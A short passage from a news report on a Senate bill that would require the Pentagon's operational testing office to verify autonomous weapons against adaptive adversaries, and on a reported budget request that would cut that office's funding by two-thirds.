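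The Pentagon may also have fewer people to check the results. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to verify that autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
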